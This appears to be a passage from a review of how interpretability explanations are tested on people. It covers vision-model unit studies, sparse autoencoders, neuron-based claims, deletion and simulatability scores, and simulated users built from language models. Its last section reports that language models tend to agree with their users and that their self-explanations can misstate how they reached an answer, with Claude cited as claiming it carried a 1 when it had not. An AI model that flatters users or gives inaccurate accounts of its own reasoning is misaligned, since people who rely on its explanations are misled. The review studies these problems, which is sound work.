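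Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested this with Borowski and colleagues' two-image task. They compared nine models, from GoogLeNet with 6.8 million parameters to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million labelled photographs and others on 400 million images. They picked a total of 767 units at random and had about 30 people judge each one with each kind of reference image. More than 1,900 online workers gave over 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed all the quality checks.

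Settings that produced good synthetic images for GoogLeNet failed on other models, and even two units in the same layer sometimes needed different settings. For this comparison, a program therefore searched for suitable settings for each unit. No acceptable method existed for making synthetic images for vision transformers, a newer kind of network that divides an image into patches, so people judged those models only with photographs.

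With photographs as references, people scored around 80% for every model. They did not score higher for models with more parameters or more training data, and they scored slightly lower for the newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, than for GoogLeNet. People scored higher with photographs than with synthetic images for every model tested with both. The models' accuracy at labelling photographs ranged from about 60% to 85% and had improved steadily over the years, but this improvement had not made single units easier for people to predict.

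Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel planned the study to detect differences of about ten percentage points, so they could have missed a small benefit from scale, but probably not a large one. How easy units were to understand varied much more within one model than the averages varied between models, but it was hard to predict which units people would find easy. Units were no easier if they responded in one spot of the image rather than all over it, or if they responded rarely.

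Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units in this way would take more than 200,000 responses and about $25,000. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel therefore released their data as a public dataset, ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability, so that others could look for a computed score that predicts people's answers. (Researchers have since tried.)

### Why an easy test overstates understanding

To check whether a score of 80% means that people understood most of the units fairly well, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel made the task harder for two of the models. They kept the same reference images but had people compare less extreme photographs. The easy version used photographs from the very ends of the unit's range. The next version used photographs from the 99th percentile, which still activate the unit more strongly than 99 in 100 photographs do.

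That small change sharply reduced people's accuracy, nearly to chance when the references were synthetic. People did better with photographs, but they got steadily worse as the new images moved to the 95th and then the 85th percentile. Units that people had found easy in the first version did not reliably stay easy.

Some simple arithmetic shows how this can happen. Imagine that a unit's activations follow a bell curve, and that a participant's idea of the unit has a correlation r with its real activation. If two photographs differ by Δ standard deviations in activation, the participant picks the right one with probability

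Φ( rΔ / √(2(1 − r²)) )

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. Take r = 0.2. The participant's idea then accounts for only 4% of the variation in the unit's activation (0.2²), which is a very poor understanding by most standards.

| Photographs compared | Gap Δ | Chance of a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| About 190th from the top and bottom of 1.28 million | 7.2 | 85% |
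| 99th and 1st percentile | 4.7 | 75% |
| 95th and 5th percentile | 3.3 | 68% |
| 85th and 15th percentile | 2.1 | 62% |
| Two photographs picked at random | varies | 56% |

These figures show that a vague idea of what a unit responds to is enough to pass when the two choices are as different as possible. If a unit responds to a particular curve of fur, someone who has only noticed "something furry" can tell a close-up of a spaniel from a photo of a car park, but not one dog from another. The figures aren't estimates of what participants knew, because real activations don't follow a bell curve exactly.

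The harder test may have been unfair if a unit responds to one thing at its highest activations and another at lower ones, because the reference images would then have given people no chance. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel looked for separate peaks in the units' activations, which would have suggested this, and found a single peak with a smooth tail. This is somewhat reassuring, though a smooth tail could still contain a mixture. If the units do respond to other things at lower activations, the reference images were an incomplete explanation, which is also useful to know.

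People also have trouble inferring what suppresses a feature from what activates it. In *Understanding Inhibition Through Maximally Tense Images* (2024), 48 people saw images that strongly activated a feature but could not easily identify the image that suppressed it most.

Another weakness of the two-image task is that participants can sometimes work out the right answer without knowing what activates the unit. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of the unit's range, which contain almost no information about what activates it. Scores should have fallen to 50%, but they were 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for the vision transformer ViT-B/32, both models from the 2023 study. Participants could still use the weakly activating references to rule out an answer. For example, if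 those references all showed corn, a new photograph of corn was the wrong answer.

This also changes the comparison between models. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel had found scores of 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. After subtracting what people achieved by elimination, ResNet-50 is 23 points above its baseline and ViT-B/32 is about 26, so the order reverses. The control covered only these two models, so its effect on the ranking of the other seven is unknown. The broad finding that scale brought no large improvement probably still holds, but small differences between models in the 2023 results shouldn't carry much weight. The covering task doesn't have this problem, because its baseline comes from a group that sees no references.

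### Are single units the right thing to explain?

All the experiments on units assume that a single unit can be explained on its own. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel acknowledge this, and add that people's better-than-chance scores suggest the assumption isn't entirely wrong. But if a network stores its concepts in combinations of units, people may have struggled because single units were the wrong things to ask them about.

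The best-known example is a unit in Inception V1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers at Anthropic (2023) concluded from cases like this that individual units are not a natural way for people to understand a network. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that when a network represents more concepts than it has units, some concepts must share units.

A network could use the same units for two concepts and still tell them apart. Suppose a cat produces activations of 0.8 in unit A and 0.6 in unit B, while a car produces 0.8 and −0.6. Unit A responds equally to both, so its top photographs will look like a senseless mixture. But the weighted sum 0.6A + 0.8B is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 for the cat and 0.48 − 0.48 = 0 for the car. The network therefore separates cats from cars along a direction that combines the two units.

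A sparse autoencoder looks for such directions automatically. It approximates a layer's activations h as

h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

where b is a constant, each d is a learned direction, and each z is the strength of that direction for the current input, with nearly all the z's at zero. The hope is that each direction will then stand for one thing. Nothing in the procedure guarantees that people will recognize it, as Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, point out. They add that researchers who work on these autoencoders for images very often check only the approximation and the structure of the directions, and leave out user studies.

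Some early evidence supported the other side. *Network Dissection* (2017) counted how many recognizable concepts matched single units in a layer of an image network. It then rotated the layer's coordinates at random, which keeps all the information but replaces each unit with a mixture of units. If units were no easier to interpret than other directions, the count should have stayed the same, but it fell, and larger rotations made it fall further. So units are easier to interpret than random mixtures, but the experiment didn't test whether they are easier to interpret than mixtures chosen to be interpretable.

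### Testing learned directions on people

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues ran the largest of the recent human tests of learned directions. They trained sparse autoencoders on six vision transformers and collected 13,400 usable responses from 377 people. Participants saw a direction's synthetic image, nine photographs that activated it strongly, and heatmaps of where it was active in each. Some then clicked where they thought the direction would be active in a new photograph, and others described it in words. Neither task included a second image to rule out, so participants couldn't answer by elimination.

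Two of the models had learned from labelled photographs in the traditional way. The other four were foundation models, which learn from very large collections without category labels and can then be used for many purposes. A score of 50 on the clicking task means the participant clicked on a spot with average activation.

| Model | Training | Clicking score |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | labelled photographs | 86.0 |
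| ViT-S (smaller) | labelled photographs | 80.3 |
| CLIP | foundation | 79.7 |
| DINOv3 | foundation | 79.6 |
| SigLIP | foundation | 71.4 |
| DINOv2 | foundation | 71.0 |

All four foundation models scored below ViT-B, which is about the same size. People also described the foundation models' directions less consistently. Participants were most confident when describing DINOv2's directions, even though DINOv2 came last on both clicking and consistency. A survey of how well people felt they understood the models would therefore have ranked one of the worst models first.

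So newer models did not prove easy to understand when learned directions replaced units, but the experiment does not show that they must be hard to understand. DINOv3 is newer than DINOv2 and did much better, and its training encourages features that respond to specific places in an image. Across the six models, people did better when the directions were concentrated in smaller areas. That differs from what Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel found for single units, and six models are too few to settle which properties matter. The experiment also provides little evidence about the effect of size, since only ViT-S differed much in size from the others, and it scored lower than the larger version of the same model.

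A high clicking score may also come partly from guessing. If directions tend to be active on the main object, a participant can score above 50 by clicking on that object every time. Testing a group that saw no explanations would show how much of the 86 came from the explanations.

The experiment did not test single units on the clicking task, so it can't show that directions are easier for people than units. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues report an earlier human comparison of the two in convolutional networks. They say it showed that testing only units can hide differences between models, because superposition affects units more in some models than in others. *Sparks of Explainability* also suggests repeating the covering task with directions instead of units.

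### The return to neurons

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had abandoned neurons by mistake. Cammarata helped find some of the original examples of superposition and now thinks researchers misread them. For instance, the neuron that responded to cats and cars was responding to a V shape that both share, according to an MIT Technology Review article summarized by *Media Monitor* (2026).

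Cammarata blames the confusing late layers of Inception V1 on faults in its design. Cammarata retrained the network with ordinary improvements, keeping the same size and data, and found 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret. Preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, suggested that about 90% of neurons have one main job, if their positive and negative activations count separately. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and notes that the percentage depends on what counts as one job.

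A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested a related model. AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron, and a judge model used the descriptions to distinguish random text from passages that activated the neuron, with 95% accuracy. A model also used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

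Researchers at Anthropic came to a similar view by looking at how neurons affect a model's output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron that is active for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of a Gospel. In both cases, the neuron makes the model more likely to output "John". Shone and Dunlap estimate that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

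The reference images in the human experiments show what activates a unit but not what the unit then does. A participant who saw the two passages about John might reasonably give up on the neuron, though one word about its effect would make its role clear. People might do better on the two-image task if the explanation also included the unit's effect, so their scores so far don't establish a limit on how understandable units can be.

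But the new claims about neurons are not based on human tests of the kind Borowski and colleagues introduced. The 90% comes from audits, the 95% from a judge model, and the 1% from measurements inside a network, which Shone and Dunlap checked by switching neurons off or moving their outputs. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) adds evidence that neurons are useful in practice. They detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, though usually less well than classifiers trained for the purpose, and they steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods. These results are good reasons to study neurons, but they don't measure what a person learns by reading a description of one.

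The 95% also resembles the easy version of the two-image task, because a strongly activating passage and a random one are usually very different. Tigges and colleagues find that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are extreme, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, so a description that fails for moderate activations may still cover what matters. That argument would not help with the image experiments, because people already did much worse at the 99th percentile, which is within the extreme range. Those experiments used different models, though, and people saw pictures instead of descriptions.

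The two bodies of evidence seem to conflict on whether newer models are easier to understand. Cammarata finds that improved designs made late layers much easier to read, while people in the 2023 experiment found newer designs no easier than the original Inception V1. Borowski and colleagues' participants also did well across most layers of that network, including layers that Cammarata considers a mess. Perhaps the task was easy enough that people could do well even on messy layers. Researchers could test this by giving people the original and the retrained network with photographs from the 99th percentile and below, and seeing whether the retrained one is easier to predict.

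Even if people could understand each neuron, they would still have many to read. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open language models need on each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest. A person could understand any one of those neurons and still not know why the model chose a word. Among critics quoted by MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the top models' inner workings.

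inneratom-ai plans a labelling study of the 90% claim. A human prediction test wouldn't have to be expensive either. At the price that Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel give for GoogLeNet, 30 answers for each of 84 neurons would cost about $315. Passages of text take longer to read than photographs, so the real bill would be higher, but it would be small next to the cost of the research it would check.

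## Can computed scores or simulated users replace human participants?

The cost of a human test depends on how much is being tested. Colin and colleagues put the cost of testing one heatmap method on one task at about $50, which nearly any research group can afford. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel estimate that testing every unit of GoogLeNet, a small, old network, would cost about $25,000. A researcher who adjusts a method ten times a day also can't recruit new participants each time.

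A program that predicted how well people would do with an explanation could give a result in seconds. Researchers could also train a network to score well on it, which they can't do with volunteers. Most programs in use compute how faithful an explanation is. Others estimate people's answers directly or use a language model as the participant. The best-tested program matches people's answers closely, but only on one narrow task.

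### How a faithfulness score works

One popular score is deletion, which Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, proposed for heatmaps of images. It works like this:

1. Rank the pixels of a photograph by how important the heatmap says they are.
2. Remove the most important ones, for example by turning them grey, and record the probability that the classifier now gives to its original label.
3. Keep removing pixels in order until none are left.
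4. Plot the probability against the share of pixels removed, and measure the area under the curve.

If the heatmap found the pixels that matter, the probability drops early and the area is small. Suppose a classifier that relies on snow labels a photograph "wolf" with a probability of 0.95. One heatmap marks the snow and another marks the animal:

| Pixels removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
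|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow heatmap | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.26 |
| Animal heatmap | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

The snow heatmap scores better, as it should. A companion score, insertion, instead adds pixels in order of importance and is higher when the probability rises early.

Similar scores exist for text. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024) uses two of them. Comprehensiveness is how often the output changes when the most important words are removed, and sufficiency is how often it stays the same when only those words are kept. Explanations that marked single words did better on comprehensiveness, while explanations that linked phrases did better on sufficiency. So the choice of score can determine which kind of explanation looks more faithful.

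Deletion also produces photographs full of grey holes, unlike the classifier's training images, so the probability may fall because the picture is strange and not because the missing pixels mattered. The ROAR variant avoids this by retraining the classifier after each round of removal, but then it partly measures the retrained classifiers. Colin and colleagues add that the result depends on what replaces the missing pixels, and that a heatmap method has an advantage if it uses the same replacement internally.

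Petsiuk, Das and Saenko deliberately left people out of the deletion metric because people can't judge whether an explanation shows the true cause of a model's output. They were right about that, but it means deletion was not designed to measure helpfulness. As described earlier, deletion scores did not predict how much heatmaps helped Colin and colleagues' participants, but those heatmaps differed in more than their faithfulness. Finding out whether faithfulness matters to people required an experiment that changed only a heatmap's faithfulness.

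### Does a more accurate heatmap help people more?

Baer and colleagues did this in 2026 with the artificial curves described earlier. Each curve was 200 time points long, and a peak or valley 30 points wide determined its class. The rest of the curve had random peaks and valleys of about the same size, so it was hard to see which one determined the class without a heatmap.

Baer and colleagues used no real AI model or explanation method. They knew the rule because they had written it, so they could draw a heatmap of any accuracy. A fully correct heatmap covered the decisive stretch. To make a less correct one, they slid the highlighted area to one side until only 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped that stretch. They kept the colours and smoothness the same.

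Each of the 200 participants saw heatmaps of only one accuracy. They predicted the AI's class for 20 curves, learning the right answer after each, then for 20 more without feedback.

| Overlap | Sideways shift | People | Mean accuracy | Named the right rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | none | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 4.5 points | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 9 points | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 13.5 points | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

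Guessing would give 50%. So accuracy does matter to people, at least in this experiment, which shows cause and effect rather than a correlation. A surprisingly small error, a nine-point shift that is less than a twentieth of the curve's width, wiped out most of the benefit.

The result for the step from 100% to 85% is inconclusive. People did 6.6 percentage points worse, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 14.8 points worse to 1.7 points better. Baer and colleagues had decided in advance that a loss of ten points, or two extra mistakes in 20, would be large enough to matter. The interval includes both larger losses and no loss, so the study is not evidence that people fail to notice a 15% error.

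Accuracy fell significantly, by 8.1 points, between the 85% and 70% levels. It fell by only 1.9 points between 70% and 55%, and Baer and colleagues could rule out a drop of ten points or more. They interpret this as a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70%, below which further errors make little difference.

The flat part may simply be flat because people with 70% heatmaps were already only about four points above guessing and could not do much worse. The two drops before that were similar (6.6 and 8.1 points), so a steady decline that stops once people are guessing would fit these averages about as well as a sharp threshold. Baer and colleagues say that testing more levels between 100% and 70% would help locate the threshold.

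In either case, a faithfulness score could keep improving without helping anyone. A researcher could raise a heatmap's overlap from 55% to 70% and report a clear gain, while readers still did little better than guessing.

Participants also differed in ways the averages don't show. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of 51 participants predicted at least 80% of the outputs, while many others stayed near chance. If 45% of a group scored 92% and everyone else guessed, the group would average 69%, though hardly anyone would score 69%. As the heatmaps got worse, fewer people worked out how to predict the AI. With 70% or 55% overlap, nobody scored above 75%.

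Even a perfectly faithful heatmap was not enough for more than half of its readers. It showed them where to look, but they had to work out for themselves that peaks meant one class and valleys the other. A faithfulness score can't detect this problem, because the heatmap accurately reflects the model.

People who predicted the outputs well did not always know the rule, as mentioned earlier, and the reverse was also true. With 85% heatmaps, 17 people named the right rule, but only 8 of them predicted at least 80% of the outputs. Some of this mismatch may be noise, since an answer that merely mentioned "peaks" could count as correct. But a program that gives one number for "understanding" would have to estimate one of these abilities, and its users would need to know which.

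People's own ratings wouldn't have been a good substitute either. With fully correct heatmaps, 59% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked. When the heatmaps were 70% correct, 40% still agreed, and when they were 55% correct, 37% did, even though both groups were nearly guessing. The ratings were related to accuracy only when the heatmaps were fully correct, and then mainly among people who predicted well.

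An artificial task like this can show that heatmap accuracy affects people when they have no other knowledge to use, but not how accurate a real heatmap needs to be. Overlap with a known region and a deletion score measure different things, so 85% overlap can't be converted into a deletion score that is good enough. Real heatmaps also have other kinds of errors, such as specks scattered over the whole picture. A small shift may matter less on a photograph, because a viewer who sees a highlight next to a wolf's ear can guess that it belongs on the ear.

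Every group saw some heatmap, so it's also unclear whether the 70% heatmaps were useless or misleading. The simulated AI was always right, but a real heatmap may have to show that a model is using a bad rule, and readers may find that harder to accept.

### Scores checked against people's answers

Another way to build a substitute is to write a program that predicts the results of a human test. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) did this for the two-image task, in which people pick which of two new photographs activates a unit more. It used the public dataset of human answers from the 2023 comparison of nine models.

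Their Machine Interpretability Score replaces the participant with a measure of how similar two images look to people. Call the new photographs q⁺ (strongly activating) and q⁻ (weakly activating), and the two sets of reference photographs E⁺ and E⁻. Let s(q, E) be the average similarity between a new photograph and a set of references. The estimated chance of a right answer is

p = σ( α × [ (s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)) − (s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻)) ] )

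where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability, and α sets how confident the program is. The score for a unit is the average of p over 20 pairs of photographs.

Suppose q⁺ has a similarity of 0.5 to the strongly activating references and 0.3 to the weakly activating ones, while q⁻ has similarities of 0.3 and 0.4. The part in square brackets is then 0.2 − (−0.1) = 0.3. With α = 6, p is about 0.86, so this would be an easy pair.

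Only α comes from the human data, and Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel set it using 5% of the units, so the program had little opportunity to memorize people's answers. Across all the units in the dataset, the score's correlation with people's accuracy was 0.80. Even a perfect program would reach only about 0.82, because each unit's human result comes from only about 30 answers and luck alone can easily move it by seven percentage points. For the averages of whole models, the correlation was 0.98.

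They also tested the score on new data. For GoogLeNet and another network, ResNet-50, they picked the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring of the untested units, then ran the two-image task with 236 people. People found the high-scoring units easier than random ones and the low-scoring units harder, and the correlation was 0.85. This is much better evidence than a match with old data, because the predictions were made before the new data were collected and could have been wrong.

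Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel used the score to examine more than 70 million units in 835 image models. They estimate that a human test of that size would have cost over a billion dollars. GoogLeNet scored as the easiest model to interpret, and models that labelled photographs more accurately tended to get lower scores (a correlation of about −0.5). This agrees with the finding from tests with people that newer image models are no easier to understand, and extends it to many more models.

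However, the score estimates how people would do on the two-image task, so it shares that task's weaknesses. In particular, the formula gives credit for answering by elimination, using only the weakly activating references. Suppose both new photographs in the example above were equally similar to the strongly activating references. The part in brackets would still be 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1, and p would be 0.65. An explanation can therefore score 65% even if it contains no information about what activates the unit.

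Optimizing the score, as its inventors hope researchers will, creates a further problem. When they tracked a ResNet-50 during training, its average score was above chance before the network had learned anything, rose to about 0.93 after one pass through the training photographs, and then fell as the network became more accurate. They suggest that the network first learns simple features, such as colours, and later replaces them with complex ones. If so, the easiest way to get a high score is to stop training while the network is still inaccurate.

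*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) also ran user studies to check each of its computed measures, which score how clear or how similar groups of example images are. The measures often did better than the participants, which the paper takes as a sign that computed measures can be more reliable than humans. A measure that outperforms people is useful for sorting images correctly, but it will overestimate what people can see in an explanation.

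Researchers usually use language models both to explain features inside language models and to test those explanations. One model reads passages that activate a feature and writes a description of it, and another uses the description to predict how active the feature will be on new text. In the version that *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) describes, the second model predicts a number from 0 to 10, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports that a later system cut the cost about 150-fold, partly by giving the second model a simpler detection task.

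Such scores are useful for finding descriptions that clearly don't fit, and *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) recommends them for that. They are a poor basis for comparing papers because most of the variation in scores comes from choices about the procedure, according to *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*. A high score also shows only that a language model could use the description, but a person with less patience or knowledge might not be able to.

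Some scores don't use data from people. Lalor and Guo (2022), in *Measuring algorithmic interpretability*, derive a "cognitive complexity score" from theories of learning and of computer programs. The score represents the algorithm as a flow chart and accounts for how many elements a learner must handle, how these interact, and what the learner already knows. They prove that the score has attractive properties, such as being computable by anyone for any algorithm. They also argue, reasonably, that a theory can explain why one algorithm is harder to understand than another, while a user study only shows that it is. But proofs about the formula can't show that the theory is right about what people find difficult.

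### Language models as simulated users

A simulated user takes the same test as a human participant. The best-known procedure for this is ConSim, which Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *ConSim*, designed for explanations that describe a text classifier in terms of concepts. The simulated user is a language model, and the test has three phases:

1. The language model reads a description of the task. In some versions it also reads which concepts generally count towards each class. For a classifier that guesses people's professions from short biographies, one of the concepts might be a group of words about teeth.
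2. It sees example texts with the classifier's outputs, sometimes with the concepts that mattered for each one.
3. It predicts the classifier's outputs for new texts, without explanations.

The score is the share of outputs it predicts correctly, compared with a run that had no explanations.

Poché and colleagues ran 24,560 versions of this test with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini for about $7. They compared several ways of finding concepts inside a classifier. Non-negative matrix factorization, the technique that CRAFT uses for images, ranked first, and two older techniques did worse than no explanation. The ranking was nearly the same when the researchers repeated part of the experiment with two of Google's Gemini models.

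Three language models can agree with each other and all differ from people, so their agreement is only limited evidence of how people would respond. Poché and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models and people reached similar conclusions, but they acknowledge that "there is no actual proof" that people would produce the same ranking.

Poché and colleagues' results already contained a warning sign. When the language model could see the real class names, explanations made no detectable difference. They suspected that the model was doing the classification task itself, so they ran other versions in which "surgeon" became "Class_0", and there the explanations clearly helped.

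In 2026 Antonin Poché and a partly different team examined both versions in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*. They broadly reproduced the original ranking, then added more datasets, four newer language models, and two other kinds of explanation (heatmaps over words and written reasons). With real class names, explanations still produced only small gains for three of the four language models, but the pattern reversed for the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B.

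Several results suggest that the language models were mostly solving the task on their own. In one condition, they saw only the task description and the class names, with no examples of the classifier's behaviour. They still predicted more than 70% of its outputs on several datasets. The classifier was right on half of the test texts and wrong on the other half, so a simulated user that always gave the true label would score only 50%. To reach 70%, it must match at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes as well:

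0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7

The language models had no information about those mistakes, so they presumably made similar ones because the same texts were misleading. If a physician's biography reads like a surgeon's, both the classifier and the simulated user may answer "surgeon". Balancing right and wrong outputs protects well against human participants who know the true label, but not against a simulated user that shares the classifier's errors.

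The quality of the explanation also made surprisingly little difference to the simulated user's scores. For a classifier that distinguishes dentists, physicians and surgeons, one technique described the dentist class with words like "D.D.S.", "Dentistry" and "teeth". Another presented "Scholarship", "Ph.D." and "Professor" as evidence against that class. The first explanation is more informative, but the simulated user scored 71.2% with either. Explicitly telling it to imitate the classifier tended to lower its scores.

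This doesn't prove that the simulated users ignored the explanations, because most of the explanations may have contained little new information. The gains were clearest on a dataset of emotions that are hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, where a language model's own judgement would be least useful. That fits the idea of a shortcut, and it also suggests that simulated users may respond to explanations when the task is hard enough.

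Hiding the class names creates a different problem, because an explanation can then score well just by revealing them. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* tested this with a deliberately empty explanation, which gives the name of the predicted class as the only concept. Next to a biography labelled "Class_0", it would say "surgeon". The simulated user then knows what Class_0 means and can classify new biographies by itself, without learning anything about how the classifier decides. The empty explanation beat every real method in every test with hidden names. Removing the names from the explanations wouldn't fully solve this, because a list like "scalpel, operation, theatre" also reveals the class.

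A person would probably benefit from the same leak, so the fault is in the test, not the language model. But a researcher who runs thousands of automatic tests may never look at an explanation and notice that it's empty. The paper recommends always including an empty explanation in the comparison, testing more on texts that the classifier gets wrong, and using several language models.

Even without these shortcuts, a program may be able to use information that people can't. In Chandrasekaran and colleagues' experiment on questions about photographs, heatmaps helped a small neural network predict a model's failures but gave people no significant benefit. Sun and colleagues' simulated user is a new model with the same design as the model it has to predict. It is trained on a large set of examples and also has the explanations during the test. A person who has studied 16 examples and can't look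 back at them has much less information. ConSim's rankings also tended to agree with faithfulness scores, unlike the performance of Colin and colleagues' participants. The two studies used different kinds of explanations, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but the difference is what one would expect if explanations score higher with simulated users for information that people miss.

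People and language models agree more easily on ratings. In a pilot study from *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), four people and two language models rated synthetic images of 100 features from 1 to 4, and all six gave the same method the highest marks. But they rated how clear the images looked, and clear images don't always help people predict what a feature will respond to.

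### A simulated user with human limits

Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *CoAX*, took the opposite approach and built a simulated user that forgets things and makes human mistakes. They first asked 20 students to think aloud while predicting an AI's output from tables with five entries, such as a wine's alcohol and acidity. Each student used two of three versions of the table: one without an explanation, one that showed how important each entry was, and one with bars that showed both how important each entry was and which output it favoured.

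The students used four main strategies. Some picked a few entries that seemed to matter and ignored the rest. Others looked at the entries marked as important and tried to remember a similar case. Others added up the evidence for each output. A few treated the importance scores themselves as the pattern, which is a mistake because the same entry can be important for opposite reasons.

CoAX turns each strategy into a small program based on memory. It remembers earlier examples and predicts an output with probability

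P(output) = (total weight of remembered examples with that output) / (total weight of all remembered examples)

An example gets more weight the more it resembles the current case and the more recent it is. With the setting Bin Rawshan and colleagues use, the weight is divided by the square root of the number of steps since the example appeared, so an example from four steps ago counts half as much as an equally similar one from the previous step. Very old examples get no weight.

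They then collected predictions from 335 people online and fitted the programs to each person's answers. When people saw importance scores, CoAX gave their actual answers a typical probability of about 68%, compared with 55% for the best of three ordinary machine learning models. When people saw the bars with directions, the probabilities were about 73% and 65%.

But CoAX has more adjustable settings than some of the other models, and a model with more settings can fit almost any answers more closely. On BIC, a standard measure that penalizes extra settings, CoAX was only slightly ahead when people saw importance scores or no explanation, and behind two of the three other models when they saw the bars. Bin Rawshan and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.988 between the average accuracy of simulated and real groups. However, they took the simulated users' settings and mix of strategies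 from those same real people, so the correlation doesn't test predictions about new people.

Unlike a computed score, CoAX offers a possible reason for failure. When people saw importance scores, the best-fitting strategy for between 22% and 35% of sessions ignored those scores. People who added up the evidence did best. A designer could respond by teaching that strategy, which they would not learn about from a deletion score.

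Bin Rawshan and colleagues also ran experiments on simulated users alone, with up to 13 training examples and up to nine table entries. When the simulated users could see the directional bars, they were highly accurate from the start and didn't improve with more training. This probably reflects the design of the test more than understanding, since anyone who can add up the bars can see which output wins without learning anything about the model. Simulated users will reproduce a flaw like this as readily as they reproduce human behaviour.

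They present these results as hypotheses and write that "real user studies must still be conducted for conclusive claims". Their strategies came from students, and they expect that experts or older people might reason differently.

### When a substitute is justified

A computed score or simulated user can stand in for human participants only if it predicts how people do on the task that the claim is about. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel's score does this for one task with photographs, so researchers can reasonably use it to choose which units to study or to compare many image models on that task. That doesn't justify using it to claim that a doctor will understand a scan. Researchers can use a deletion score to test faithfulness and to discard heatmaps that have little to do with the model, but it doesn't measure what people learn.

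The check against people should use new data, as the test with 236 people did. It should also include some bad explanations. A score tested only on decent heatmaps may rate a placebo highly, and simulated users preferred an explanation that merely named the class. If a substitute can't distinguish a useful explanation from an empty one, there is little reason to trust its ranking of the useful ones.

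A good overall correlation can still be too weak for choosing among the best methods. Suppose a score has a correlation of r = 0.8 with people's performance across all methods, good and bad. If a researcher looks only at the leading methods, whose scores vary k times as much as those of the whole set, the correlation among them is roughly

r′ = rk / √(1 − r² + r²k²)

With k = 0.3, it drops to 0.37. The score still separates good methods from terrible ones, but it is a poor guide to which good method is best, which is the comparison papers about new methods usually need.

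It therefore makes sense to use scores to narrow a long list of methods, and then test the highest-scoring ones on people. Researchers should also test a few low-scoring methods, because otherwise they will never find out when a good method has scored badly. At Colin and colleagues' price, a study with three high-scoring methods, two low-scoring ones and a group without explanations would cost about $300 for one task. With some 30 people per group, it would show whether a score was badly wrong, but it would not detect a difference of a few points between two methods.

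The check also goes out of date. A score that matched people on photographs may fail on synthetic images, and one that worked for existing methods may fail once researchers design new methods to do well on it. A new audience is another reason to repeat the check, because explanations can help novices and hurt experts, as in the study that Rong and colleagues cite. Testing those explanations on a simulated user built from the novices' answers would have missed the harm to experts.

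## Do a language model's explanations of its own answers help people predict it?

Anyone who uses a language model can ask it to explain an answer and get a fluent reply in ordinary words, but there is only weak evidence that these explanations help people predict the model. In an experiment from January 2026, people predicted a model's answers correctly 61.4% of the time without its explanations and 63.4% of the time with them. Studies in which other language models read the explanations instead of people have found larger gains.

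Self-explanations need their own test because they are easy to believe. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers train models to write coherent, helpful text, and that models tend to agree with their users. An explanation will therefore often fit what the reader already thinks. The paper cites studies in which people found explanations persuasive even when the model's answer was wrong.

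The explanation also may not describe how the model reached its answer. The model generates the explanation the same way it generates the answer, without a record of the computation that produced the answer. For example, Claude said it had carried the 1 when it had actually added the numbers using a different method. Asking for an explanation can even change the answer.

Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that researchers can check whether a self-explanation is faithful to how the model reached its answer by deleting the words it cites. A language model may still predict a text's sentiment after all the emotional words are removed, or change its answer because of a missing comma. Researchers can test whether an explanation helps people predict the model's answers without determining what happened inside the model.

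### Precision and generality

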